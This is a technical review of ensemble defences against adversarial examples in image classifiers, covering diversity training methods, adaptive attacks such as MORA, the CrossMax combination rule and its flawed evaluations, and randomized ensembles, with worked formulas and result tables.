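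Mixing a purifier with an adversarially trained classifier can be expected to help somewhat, because the purifier attack is aimed at an ordinary classifier, and changes that fool an ordinary classifier rarely fool an adversarially trained one at small budgets. The mix looks less safe against attacks aimed at the adversarially trained classifier. These tend to alter large, meaningful parts of an object, and a purifier designed to remove fine noise may leave such changes in place.

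*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review, provides the closest available measurements. It tests many attacks made on an undefended ResNet-50 against targets that include an adversarially trained model, a denoiser, randomised smoothing (which classifies noisy copies of the image) and two purifiers. Against these five defences, a basic iterative attack succeeded between 5.9% and 42.3% of the time, and a stronger one, GRA, between 41.3% and 75.4%. Attacks made on one substitute model can therefore threaten quite different defences. But the perturbation budget was 16/255, and the adversarially trained model failed about 40% of the time under almost every attack, which suggests that much of its error had little to do with the particular attack. The success rates also do not show whether the same altered image fooled several defences.

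To test whether mixing families helps, researchers would need to measure transfer in both directions at a small budget, with different classifiers behind the purifiers. Even low transfer would not show that mixing helps, because a joint attack on the whole ensemble might still succeed.

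## Combining and diversifying members, and the attacks that defeat them jointly

Designers have tried to give ensemble members different weaknesses, either by combining existing defences that work in different ways or by training the members to differ from the start. Both kinds of ensemble lost most of their reported robustness when an attack targeted all the members together.

### Three combinations of weak defences

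In 2017, He and colleagues attacked three systems that combine several checks and reject an image if it looks altered. They drew 100 test images, discarded any that the classifier already got wrong, and searched for small successful changes by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(F(x′), y)

Here J is a penalty that falls as the output F(x′) approaches what the attacker wants, and c sets its weight relative to the size of the change. "Distortion" below means ‖x′ − x‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Attacking a combination mainly meant rewriting the penalty to cover every part of the combination.

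Feature squeezing compares a classifier's outputs on the original, reduced-colour and smoothed copies of an image, and raises an alarm if any two differ by more than 0.3076 in total. An attacker therefore needs all three copies to produce the same wrong answer with similar outputs. He et al. searched for such images by following the gradients for the original and smoothed copies, weighted equally. The search ignored the reduced-colour copy because rounding the colours destroys the gradient. They then kept the altered images whose three outputs were close enough to pass. The attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-10 has no official threshold, but the outputs for its altered images differed less on average than those for the originals.

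The "specialists+1" ensemble uses 21 networks for the ten MNIST digits. One is a generalist that chooses among all ten. For each digit there are two specialists, one for the digits that attacks most often turn it into and one for all the others, so every digit falls within the range of exactly ten specialists. If the generalist and the ten relevant specialists agree, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages all 21, which lowers the confidence and marks the image as suspect. The attacker picks a wrong digit y* and minimises

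‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*)

where the sum runs over the 11 networks that can answer y*. All 11 then had to give the same wrong answer, with more confidence than the average for unaltered images. This also worked on every image. It took less distortion than average when y* was a digit that attacks commonly produce, which is the case the specialists were there to catch.

The last system joins three detectors whose designers never meant them to work together. Two are networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, one from the pixels and one from the classifier's inner layers. The other checks whether the activity in the classifier's final hidden layer is unusual. The system rejects an image if any detector fires. Let Dⱼ(x) be detector j's score, which is positive when it fires, and let D(x) be the largest of the three scores. He and colleagues built a single classifier G with one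 extra class, "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for each of the N ordinary classes

G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

If any detector fires, the multiplier exceeds 1 and the extra class gets the highest score, provided that the largest ordinary score is positive. An ordinary attack that makes G output a wrong class other than "adversarial" therefore fools the classifier and evades all three detectors.

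| Combination | Dataset | Undefended classifier | Strongest part tested alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 (fewer colours) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 (fewer colours) | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | – | 3.65 (generalist, high confidence) | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

Fooling the full feature-squeezing system took 23% more distortion than fooling its strongest component on MNIST, and adding the specialists to the generalist raised the required distortion by 6%. On CIFAR-10, the attack on the full feature-squeezing system needed less distortion than the attack on colour reduction alone. The full system is very unlikely to be weaker, because an image that passes the combined check will nearly always fool the reduced-colour copy too. More likely, the search against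 that copy alone missed smaller changes that would have worked, so the distortions in the table are upper bounds.

An earlier version of the same study gave the specialists' contribution as 81% rather than 6%. The larger figure matches a comparison with the 1.38 in the first row. The later comparison is fairer because the 1.38 came from an attack that could aim for any wrong digit and did not need high confidence.

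He and colleagues describe all these distortions as small. This is right for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.601 means a typical change in pixel value of about 3 on the 0–255 scale. But the distortion of 4.76 on MNIST means a typical change of about 43, which is easy to see even if the digit stays legible.

They suggest that transfer explains why the three detectors add so little to one another. Examples made against one detector fooled another 18% to 96% of the time. For the two stronger detectors, the rates were only 43% and 51%, yet a joint search still found small changes that evaded all three.

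### Training members to differ

ADP, GAL and DVERGE change how the members learn. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced ADP. They argued that accurate networks cannot differ much on the correct class without losing accuracy, so they should differ in how they share out the remaining probability among the wrong classes. A change that pushes one member towards "dog" might then push another towards "truck". For an image with correct label y, ADP minimises

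Σₘ CEₘ − α · H(p̄) − β · log det(VᵀV)

where

- CEₘ = −log pₘ(x)ᵧ is member m's ordinary classification loss
- p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, and H is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out
- V is a matrix with one column per member, containing that member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1
- α and β set the importance of the two added terms

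The determinant is the squared volume that the columns span. For two members it is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their columns, so it is 0 if both members divide the leftover probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions. Because probabilities cannot be negative, the determinant reaches its maximum of 1 only if no two members give leftover probability to the same wrong class. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term would have no effect alone. It depends on how the leftover probability is divided and not on its amount, so the best solution would still give the correct class a probability of 1. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, so the diversity term can affect how it is divided.

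ADP shapes the outputs only at the training images. It does not limit how quickly those outputs change nearby, and nothing in the formula stops one altered image from lowering every member's probability for the correct class.

GAL works on gradients instead. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) minimise

(1/M) Σₘ CEₘ + λ · log Σₐ<ᵦ exp(cos(gₐ, gᵦ))

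where gₐ and gᵦ are the gradients of two members' losses with respect to the image, the sum runs over all pairs of members, and λ sets the importance of the penalty. Taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials gives a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine, so training works hardest on the most closely aligned pair. As Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues summarise the reasoning, members whose losses rise in the same direction should have more adversarial examples in common.

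GAL can spread the members' gradients only so far, because the average cosine among M directions cannot fall below −1/(M − 1). For eight members, the best possible result is gradients about 98° apart. In that arrangement, gradients of equal length sum to zero, so an attacker who follows the sum gets no direction, even if each member is easy to fool. GAL can therefore make a standard attack fail without making any member more robust.

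DVERGE trains each member on the weaknesses of the others. Suppose x is a picture of a frog and xₛ a picture of a dog. The method first looks for a slightly altered dog picture that member j processes as if it were the frog:

x̃ = the z that minimises ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)‖₂², subject to ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

where hⱼ is the output of a randomly chosen layer of member j. Each other member i then learns to call x̃ a dog, by minimising

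Σⱼ≠ᵢ CE(pᵢ(x̃), yₛ)

averaged over random images and layers, where yₛ is the label "dog". Member i thus learns to ignore the fragile features that mislead member j. The original formula also included the usual loss on unaltered images. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, explain why the practical version can omit it: when x and xₛ belong to the same class, x̃ is close to an ordinary training example anyway.

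DVERGE is much closer to adversarial training than ADP or GAL are, because its members train on altered images throughout, though these images target the other members. Part of its robustness may therefore come from stronger members and not from the differences between them.

### Adaptive attacks on ADP and error-correcting codes

Tramèr and colleagues picked ADP and a design based on error-correcting codes as two of the ensembles that looked strongest in 2020. Their attack on ADP reduced its robust accuracy from 48.4% to 0%. They started from oddities in the published results. ADP had apparently scored 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, and they thought it unlikely that it could beat a leading adversarially trained model, which scored 27.8%. An attack that starts from the original image had also done better than PGD, although the two differ only in PGD's random starting point.

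The published tests used ten steps of size ε/10, which cover only ε in total. A pixel that starts at one edge of the budget needs to travel 2ε to reach the other edge, which would explain why a random start made the attack weaker. The original evaluation used many attacks, but three were nearly the same method and would tend to fail together. Once Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for long enough, the remaining images were ones on which PGD struggled in general. Twenty steps of the attack that works back from a heavily altered image reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats reduced it to zero.

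In the code-based ensemble, where each member answers a different yes-or-no question, the system chooses the class whose pattern of correct answers is closest to the answers it receives. If every two patterns differ in at least seven places, three wrong answers cannot change the result. This protects well against random errors, but an attacker can search for an image that produces four wrong answers in places where two classes' patterns differ.

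Its designers had reported 57% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure could not be right, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then beat chance, which is 10% for ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to the code, which produced numerically unstable gradients by squashing each member's score into the range from 0 to 1, taking logarithms, applying a softmax and taking logarithms again.

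They removed the squashing and the first logarithm, and used a loss that compares the correct class's score with that of its strongest rival. Accuracy at 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts for each, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of the 100 steps. Accuracy fell below 5%. None of these changes is specific to ensembles, but the ensemble's longer chain of operations created more points where the gradients could fail.

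### How MORA reweights the members

Even a long, carefully tuned PGD attack can do badly against an ensemble. Yu and colleagues identify two reasons, and their 2022 attack, MORA, addresses both.

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, the softmax can weaken the gradient an attacker relies on. A very confident member's probabilities barely respond to a change in its logits, so that member contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The members' gradients can also cancel. Suppose an ensemble has three members, the image has only two pixels, and the directions that raise the members' losses fastest are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These sum to zero. Under a majority vote, though, the attacker needs to fool only two members and can leave out the third, which changes the sum to (0.5, 0.87). A step in that direction raises the loss of each of the first two members half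 as fast as that member's own best direction would, while making the third more certain of the right answer.

MORA looks for such steps automatically:

1. For each member, compute its lead kₘ, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. A negative lead means that the member is already wrong. Compute the ensemble's lead k_E from the combined output in the same way, and stop if it is zero or less.
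2. Weight each member by how strongly its lead affects the ensemble's lead, λₘ = ∂k_E/∂kₘ, and give members that are already wrong a weight of zero.
3. Add up the members' logits using these weights, and mix the result with the combined output in proportions β and 1 − β. Divide both parts by their current leads beforehand, so that neither swamps the other.
4. Compute the ordinary classification loss on the mixture and take a PGD step, with some momentum from earlier steps. The step size shrinks from 2ε at the start towards zero.
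5. Repeat for 100 iterations with each of five values of β from 0 to 1. The strongest version then spends another 100 iterations on each of the nine wrong classes, for 1,400 in total.

When the ensemble averages probabilities, the weight of a member that is still right is

λₘ = sᵣ(1 + sᵧ − sᵣ) / (τM)

where s is the softmax of the member's logits divided by a temperature τ, y is the correct class and r its strongest rival. With two classes and τ = 1, a member that gives the correct class 0.6 gets 24 times the weight of one that gives it 0.99. The attack would then concentrate on the wavering member. In their main experiments Yu and colleagues set τ to 5, which reduces the factor of 24 to about 1.2, so the weights mostly serve to drop members that are already wrong. For averaged logits, every member that is still right gets the same weight. A vote has no useful gradient, so MORA replaces it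 with a smooth approximation and uses the same formula.

The table shows robust accuracy for ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The figure before each slash is for PGD with 500 iterations, and the figure after it is for the strongest version of MORA. For comparison, the table includes TRS, which penalises both the alignment and the length of gradients.

| Defence and budget | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote | Averaged logits |
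|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, ε = 0.01 | 9.2% / 1.3% | 12.5% / 1.7% | 3.6% / 1.9% |
| GAL, ε = 0.01 | 53.4% / 27.4% | 49.6% / 20.2% | 53.7% / 30.7% |
| TRS, ε = 0.01 | 18.0% / 15.6% | 14.6% / 10.7% | 19.2% / 18.2% |
| DVERGE, ε = 0.01 | 59.1% / 55.6% | 53.7% / 46.1% | 61.0% / 60.5% |
| ADP, ε = 0.02 | 3.0% / 0.0% | 3.5% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GAL, ε = 0.02 | 10.8% / 3.0% | 7.3% / 1.9% | 9.8% / 3.4% |
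| TRS, ε = 0.02 | 1.7% / 1.0% | 1.2% / 0.7% | 1.8% / 1.4% |
| DVERGE, ε = 0.02 | 26.7% / 16.9% | 16.8% / 11.5% | 24.4% / 23.3% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that most ensemble defences have robustness at or near 0% at a budget of 0.02. They tested each defence with three, five and eight members under all three combination rules. Robustness was 2% or less in 27 of the 36 cases. DVERGE with eight members is the clear exception, at 11–23%. At a budget of 0.03, no case reached 5%.

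DVERGE also kept most of its reported robustness at the smallest budget. Under MORA at 0.01, with averaged probabilities, its accuracy rose from 25.3% with three members to 39.5% with five and 55.6% with eight. Extra members do seem to help this method against a strong attack, but the gain does not last as the budget grows, and eight members score at most 4.4% at 0.03. The single adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% at 8/255 (about 0.031), though under a weaker attack. That network was larger than any of these members and less accurate on unaltered images (87.3%, against 91.7% for the DVERGE ensemble).

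MORA is needed more for ensembles that average probabilities than for those that average logits. For the eight-member ensembles that average logits, AutoAttack came within a quarter of a percentage point of MORA at a perturbation size of 0.01. Under averaged probabilities, AutoAttack left GAL with 37.5% accuracy, ten points more than MORA did, so a good part of the apparent robustness came from the softmax. MORA is also practical as a test, since the full version took up to 2.8 hours on one data-centre processor for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

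Newer diversity methods rely more on adversarial training. In December 2025, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny listed methods that add adversarial training against several public models, or that use faster but weaker attacks during training. AutoAttack seems adequate for most such ensembles. On adversarially trained versions of DVERGE that average probabilities, its results are within 0.1 points of MORA's. The 2025 AutoAttack figures from Li, Guo and colleagues for adversarially trained ADP, GAL and DVERGE are therefore probably close to what MORA would give, if those ensembles also average their members' outputs. With majority voting, however, AutoAttack's figures were one to two points too high.

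Adversarial training raises robust accuracy a great deal. Deng and Mu report that adversarially trained ADP reaches 35.5% and DVERGE 39.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255, levels neither approaches without it. In Yu and colleagues' test of adversarially trained DVERGE at a budget of 0.03, robust accuracy fell from 42.7% to 39.4% when the ensemble grew from three members to eight, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.8% to 86.7%.

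### Averages, votes and the fooled minority

Averaging the members' probabilities can give the wrong answer even when most members are right. Suppose there are two classes, and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. The average is 0.42, so the ensemble answers wrongly, although a majority vote would have been right. With two classes, one member that gives the correct class zero probability can make an average of M members wrong if the others each give that class less than M/(2(M − 1)). This threshold is 0.75 for three members and 0.56 for nine, so a single fooled member can change a large ensemble's answer only on images where the others are unsure.

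Averaging logits removes even this protection, because a logit has no upper limit, so one member can in principle outweigh any number of others. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, fooling two of eight members was often enough to fool the ensemble when it averaged logits, and fooling three was often enough when it averaged probabilities.

A vote gives each member the same limited influence, however confident it is. With two classes, the attacker has to fool at least half of the members. Even so, voting does worst in the table above for GAL, TRS and DVERGE, and averaged logits do best for all four defences. This is probably because a vote also ignores the confidence of members that are right. Suppose an attack on eight members leaves five with a lead of −0.1 for the correct class and three with a lead of +3. The vote is wrong, five to three, but the average lead is about +1.1, so the average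 of the logits is right. Without adversarial training, an attacker can easily push most members just past the boundary, which changes the vote but may not change the average's prediction if a few members remain confidently correct.

Using a majority vote to hide the members' confidence from the attacker's gradients doesn't help much either. EMPIR, another ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr's team ignored the vote and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. This attack is inefficient because it is designed to fool all three networks when fooling two is enough, but it still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy at 0.1, more than three times that budget.

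Votes among more than two classes are less predictable. If three of five members are wrong but choose three different wrong classes, the two correct votes win. But if a difficult image already splits the members three to two, the attacker needs to change only one vote. Voting therefore protects against one overconfident member but leaves the ensemble exposed to any change that slightly shifts the outputs of several members.

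### Attacks through one weak member

An attacker may not need to include every member in the search. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) studied ensembles in which each member is trained on images transformed in a different way, such as by rotation, blurring or heavy compression. They tested a design with 72 transformations and five combination rules, including voting, averaging and choosing a member at random.

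The attack first uses only 100 images to find the member whose adversarial examples fool the most others. It then applies that member's transformation to the target image, runs PGD against that member alone and reverses the transformation. This works for the 12 reversible transformations, which are shifts, flips and rotations. On average, 59.7% of the PGD examples made for one such member fooled another, and attacking a single member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%.

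Some attacks that look for the smallest possible change transferred poorly, so Liao and colleagues also computed a change for each member and merged these changes within a size limit. The merged changes cut accuracy to around 20% when they came from DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary. Accuracy stayed around 70% when they came from a stronger optimisation method, whose changes are more closely tailored to each member.

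Ensembles built on irreversible transformations, such as blurring, kept about 50% accuracy under PGD whatever the combination rule, and adding members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the transformations and not from the number of models. But they tested these ensembles only on transferred examples, because an attacker cannot simply undo a blur. Earlier work by He and colleagues had already attacked through colour reduction and smoothing, so a search that included the transformations might well have lowered that accuracy.

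### A test on network traffic

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested 15 models that label records of network connections as normal or malicious. The data contained 6.3 million records, 82% of them normal. Alatawi altered malicious records using eight attacks on one neural network, then measured how often other models classified the altered records as normal.

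The plain ensembles combined nine of the models that did best on unaltered data. A majority vote let through 60% of the altered records, averaged probabilities 55%, and a meta-model trained on the members' outputs 52%. The 15 individual models let through 56% on average, less than the majority vote. With the altered records included, the ensembles' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and malicious records) was 0.87, while LightGBM alone scored 0.91 and a small neural network 0.89. LightGBM is itself built from many decision trees, so these results are not evidence against combining simple models in general.

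PGD and the one-step gradient attack, two of the three attacks that transferred best, had median success rates of between 82% and 88% against individual models. Against the plain ensembles, those rates rose to 98% and 95%. Two attacks that transferred poorly succeeded only 13% and 9% of the time against the ensembles. Combining members therefore amplified whatever most of them did, as expected with majority voting. The choice of members did not help, because several of the models that scored highest on unaltered data lost the most under attack, and the ensembles included the network on which Alatawi had computed the attacks.

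Alatawi's own defence did far better, letting through only 3% of altered records. It combines many LightGBM models and trains them to sort records into normal, malicious and adversarial. Seven of the eight attacks failed completely, and the other succeeded 27% of the time. (The abstract gives a baseline of 41% for comparison, but the detailed results give 56%.)

Most of this improvement seems to come from the training and the choice of model. Alatawi scores each defence by averaging its balanced accuracy, its F1 score and the share of altered records that it stops. A single adversarially trained LightGBM model scored 0.95, and the ensemble scored 0.98. Alatawi also trained the defence on the same eight attacks used to test it, computed on the same network. A second classifier could identify which attack had produced a record 97% of the time, so each attack leaves a recognisable trace, and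 the defence may have learned those traces instead of becoming harder to fool. An adaptive attacker would include the ensemble in the search for effective alterations and try to avoid leaving such traces. Alatawi did not test this kind of attack. The study also altered the recorded features directly, without checking whether real traffic could produce the altered values.

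## Combination rules that hide weaknesses from the tester

ADP and the code-based ensemble looked robust because their testers stopped the attack too early or ran into numerical faults. The combination rule can also make an ensemble look more robust than it is. Let R be the share of images that an ensemble classifies correctly under every change within the attacker's budget, and let R_A be the share it classifies correctly after one particular attack, A. R_A is an upper bound on R. A rule hides weaknesses when it raises R_A but barely changes R. The members are as easy to fool as before, but attack A no longer finds the changes that fool them.

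A combination rule can hide weaknesses from the tester in two ways. It may cause gradient masking, which makes the attacker's gradient useless. Or the gradient may be accurate but for the wrong objective, so that following it leads to a change that fools none of the members. CrossMax, a rule from 2024, mostly masks gradients, while choosing one member at random mostly gives the attacker a gradient for the wrong objective.

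### Checks on the attack

Nobody knows R, so a tester who doubts a result has to examine the attack.

| Check | Sign of a hidden weakness |
|---|---|
| Raise the budget until the attacker can erase the image | accuracy stays above chance |
| Compare a gradient attack with one that sees only the outputs | the attack with less information does better |
| Plot the loss around an image | spikes, or flat areas with no slope to follow |
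| Plant adversarial examples and run the attack | the attack misses some of them |
| Replace the rule with a simpler one, attack that, and transfer the result | the transferred examples beat the direct attack |

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) give an example of normal results for the second check. They attacked three adversarially trained networks with PGD, first using true gradients and then using gradients estimated from small changes in the output. As expected, accuracy was lower with true gradients (42–53%) than with estimated ones (53–65%). On networks with masked gradients, estimated gradients left lower accuracy than true ones. Those networks also failed the first check, because their accuracy stayed above zero even when the budget covered the whole range of pixel values.

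A defence can pass every check and still not be robust. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure for detecting gradient masking that works across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

### The case for CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble out of a single network by attaching a small linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152 and treating these classifiers as the members. The network receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, small shifts, and random changes of contrast and colour. The basic version uses no adversarial training.

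This design is based on the observation that an attack on the network's final answer leaves most of the earlier layers' classifiers correct. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. However, each of these attacks targeted a single layer, so a search that targets many layers at once might still find one change that fools layers throughout the network.

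The combination rule borrows an idea from the Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid cannot set the price. CrossMax similarly ignores the most enthusiastic members. It has three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
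3. Score each class by its median across members, or by its k-th highest value when the members are layers of one network.

An ensemble of three such networks scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The leading adversarially trained models of the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested which steps mattered. With ten separately trained ResNet-18 classifiers and a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction, 4% with only the first, 0% with only the second, and 22% with both. Reversing the order of the two subtractions gave 0%. In a second test, on a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training, they replaced the last step with a plain mean, and accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that accidental gradient masking would have caused a larger drop.

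This argument is weak because every variant was measured with standard attacks. If a step makes these attacks fail, removing it lowers the measured accuracy even if the step never made the system harder to fool. The rise from 4% to 22% is therefore consistent with either real robustness or masking.

### CrossMax on a small table of logits

In this invented example, three members classify a picture of a cat, and an attacker has already fooled the third. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and frog in that order.

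| Member | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Second | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Third | 0, 12, 1 | −12, 0, −11 | −12, 0, −9 |
| Combined | mean 2.3, 5.3, 0.7: dog | – | median 0, −1, −2: cat |

CrossMax works as intended here. The third member's logit of 12 swings the average but does not affect the median.

The rule also makes the attacker's gradient much less informative. Cat leads dog by 1 in the combined score, and this lead depends only on the second member. Suppose the attacker finds a change that cuts the first member's preference for cat over dog from 2 to 1.1. This brings the first member closer to being fooled, but the combined lead is still 1, so the attacker can't tell from it that the change helped. If the first member's preference falls below 1, that member determines the combined lead instead, and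 the second drops out of the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this switching as an advantage, a game of cat and mouse for the attacker.

The version for layers takes the third-highest score instead of the median, which can remove the gradient between two classes. Any class that at least three layers rank first gets a score of exactly 0. If three layers now rank dog first and the others still rank cat first, both classes score 0, and slightly altering the image changes neither score.

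Any rule that sorts or ranks creates a similar problem. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defence for ImageNet classifiers in which the last five layers each rank all 1,000 classes twice. A class earns one point for every class ranked below it, and the class with the most points wins. A rank changes only when two classes swap places, so the gradient is zero between swaps. An attacker testing such a rule has to target the scores that determine the ranks.

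### Attacking a plain average instead

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and applied two of the checks above. The loss around an image was full of spikes. Holding the random noise constant made the loss much smoother but left a pronounced local minimum where an attack could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many random draws also removed the large spikes.

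They then ran a unit test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, which plants adversarial examples. The tester retrains only the network's last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack on the modified network. The attack found a planted example for only 60% of the images.

The unit test reveals a weak attack, but the pass rate does not measure how far off the reported robustness is. AutoAttack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 27 points. If it had found 60% of the images that an attacker could turn into errors, the true loss would have been about 45 points and robust accuracy about 44%, but a better attack lowered accuracy to 11%.

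That attack's main change was to replace CrossMax with the mean of the layers' logits. Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial examples for this simplified system, then tested them on the real one. The table shows accuracy after each addition, at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defence, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
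| PGD on the plain average, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss as well | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and a second one, for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Ordinary PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because running 500 steps makes it less sensitive to the noise. The clearest evidence of masking came from switching the attack to the plain average. The resulting examples were made without regard to the real combination rule, yet when transferred they did much more damage than a direct attack on it. The last additions to the attack were up to 400 steps, up to 100 random draws for each gradient, and a loss that compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes.

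The second attack also transferred examples from the plain average. It started with a change three times the permitted size, to make promising directions easier to find, and then shrank the change to fit the limit. Used alone, it reached 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100.

These figures come from 100 images per dataset, so the choice of images adds an uncertainty of about three points either way. Zhang and colleagues tested one network without adversarial training, because the designers had not released their larger and adversarially trained versions. The results refute the claimed robustness of the basic design, but do not measure the robustness of those versions.

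As further evidence for the defence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that images attacked without a tight limit on the changes looked like the target class to a person, which often happens with robust models. Zhang and colleagues accept this observation but do not think it shows that the defence is robust. An earlier defence called ME-Net also produced recognisable changes, and adaptive attacks showed that it had little robustness.

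### The error in the first report

An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report wrongly put the defence's robust accuracy near zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could exceed 8/255.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reproduced the code and found that the total change was 8/255 after the first round, 15.8/255 after the second, 23.6/255 after the third and 30.5/255 after the fourth. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to hide the picture in noise. Fort found the mistake in December 2024. Zhang's team acknowledged it and published the corrected results given above. They now save the finished images to disk and use a separate program to check them against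 the original images and the original defence. With the budget enforced, the defence is still far weaker than its designers claimed, but its robust accuracy is not zero.

Fort's own attack, within the proper budget, left a stronger version that uses 54 layers with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fort calls this figure preliminary, and it is well below the original 48%. Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count as failures. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience altered pictures of a house and the sea, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people saw the house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the model did. A change that alters what a picture shows is a poor test of a classifier, but two hand-picked images are not enough to establish how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their changes were easy to interpret and others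 were not.

### The argument for choosing a member at random

Running one randomly chosen member on each input takes less computation than running them all, and may also improve robustness. Suppose one change to an image fools only the first of two members, another fools only the second, and no permitted change fools both. An attacker who knows which member will run always succeeds, but the attack succeeds only half the time if the operator picks a member with equal probability after the attacker has chosen the altered image.

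Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) give a general argument for this in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They model the problem as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a change for every input, and the attacker's gain is the error rate. The attacker also incurs a small penalty for each change, which rules out pointless ones.

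Under these rules, no fixed pair of attack and classifier is stable. The best attack moves only the inputs that lie close enough to the class boundary to cross it. Suppose it moves every nearby cat picture across. The strip those pictures occupied on the cat side now contains only the few dog pictures that were already there, so the defender should relabel the strip as dog. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker has a reason to change it. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee.

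Their training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT), builds such a mixture from two networks. The first undergoes ordinary adversarial training, and the second learns only from adversarial examples made for the first. In their CIFAR-10 test, the mixture scored 55% under PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. A later replication with ResNet-20 found an increase from 45.7% to 61.1%.

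### Why the averaged gradient fails

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) replicated the gain in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then showed that it was false. Pinot and colleagues had adapted PGD to their defence by following the gradient of the members' average loss, weighted by how often each member runs. Averaging over random draws is standard practice, but here it gives the attack a misleading gradient.

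Take two linear members that both classify an image correctly as long as their scores are positive:

s₁ = 0.9 + δ₁ and s₂ = 0.9 + δ₂

The attacker may choose any δ = (δ₁, δ₂) of length at most 1, so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1. The gradient of the first member's loss points along (−1, 0) and that of the second along (0, −1). With equal weights, the average points along (−1, −1), and a step of length 1 gives

δ = (−0.71, −0.71), s₁ = s₂ = 0.19

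Both members are still right, so the measured accuracy is 100%. The attacker could have chosen δ = (−1, 0), which gives s₁ = −0.1 and s₂ = 0.9. This fools the first member and reduces the expected accuracy to 50%. No permitted change lowers it further, because fooling both members requires a change of length at least 1.27.

More steps or restarts do not help. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the average loss is 0.60 at the diagonal point, where both members are right, and 0.54 at (−1, 0), where one is wrong. An attacker who keeps the result with the highest average loss will therefore discard the change that works. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw this effect in real networks. Accuracy under the averaged attack was 61.1% with a single run and 63.0% with ten random restarts, so the attack did slightly worse with restarts.

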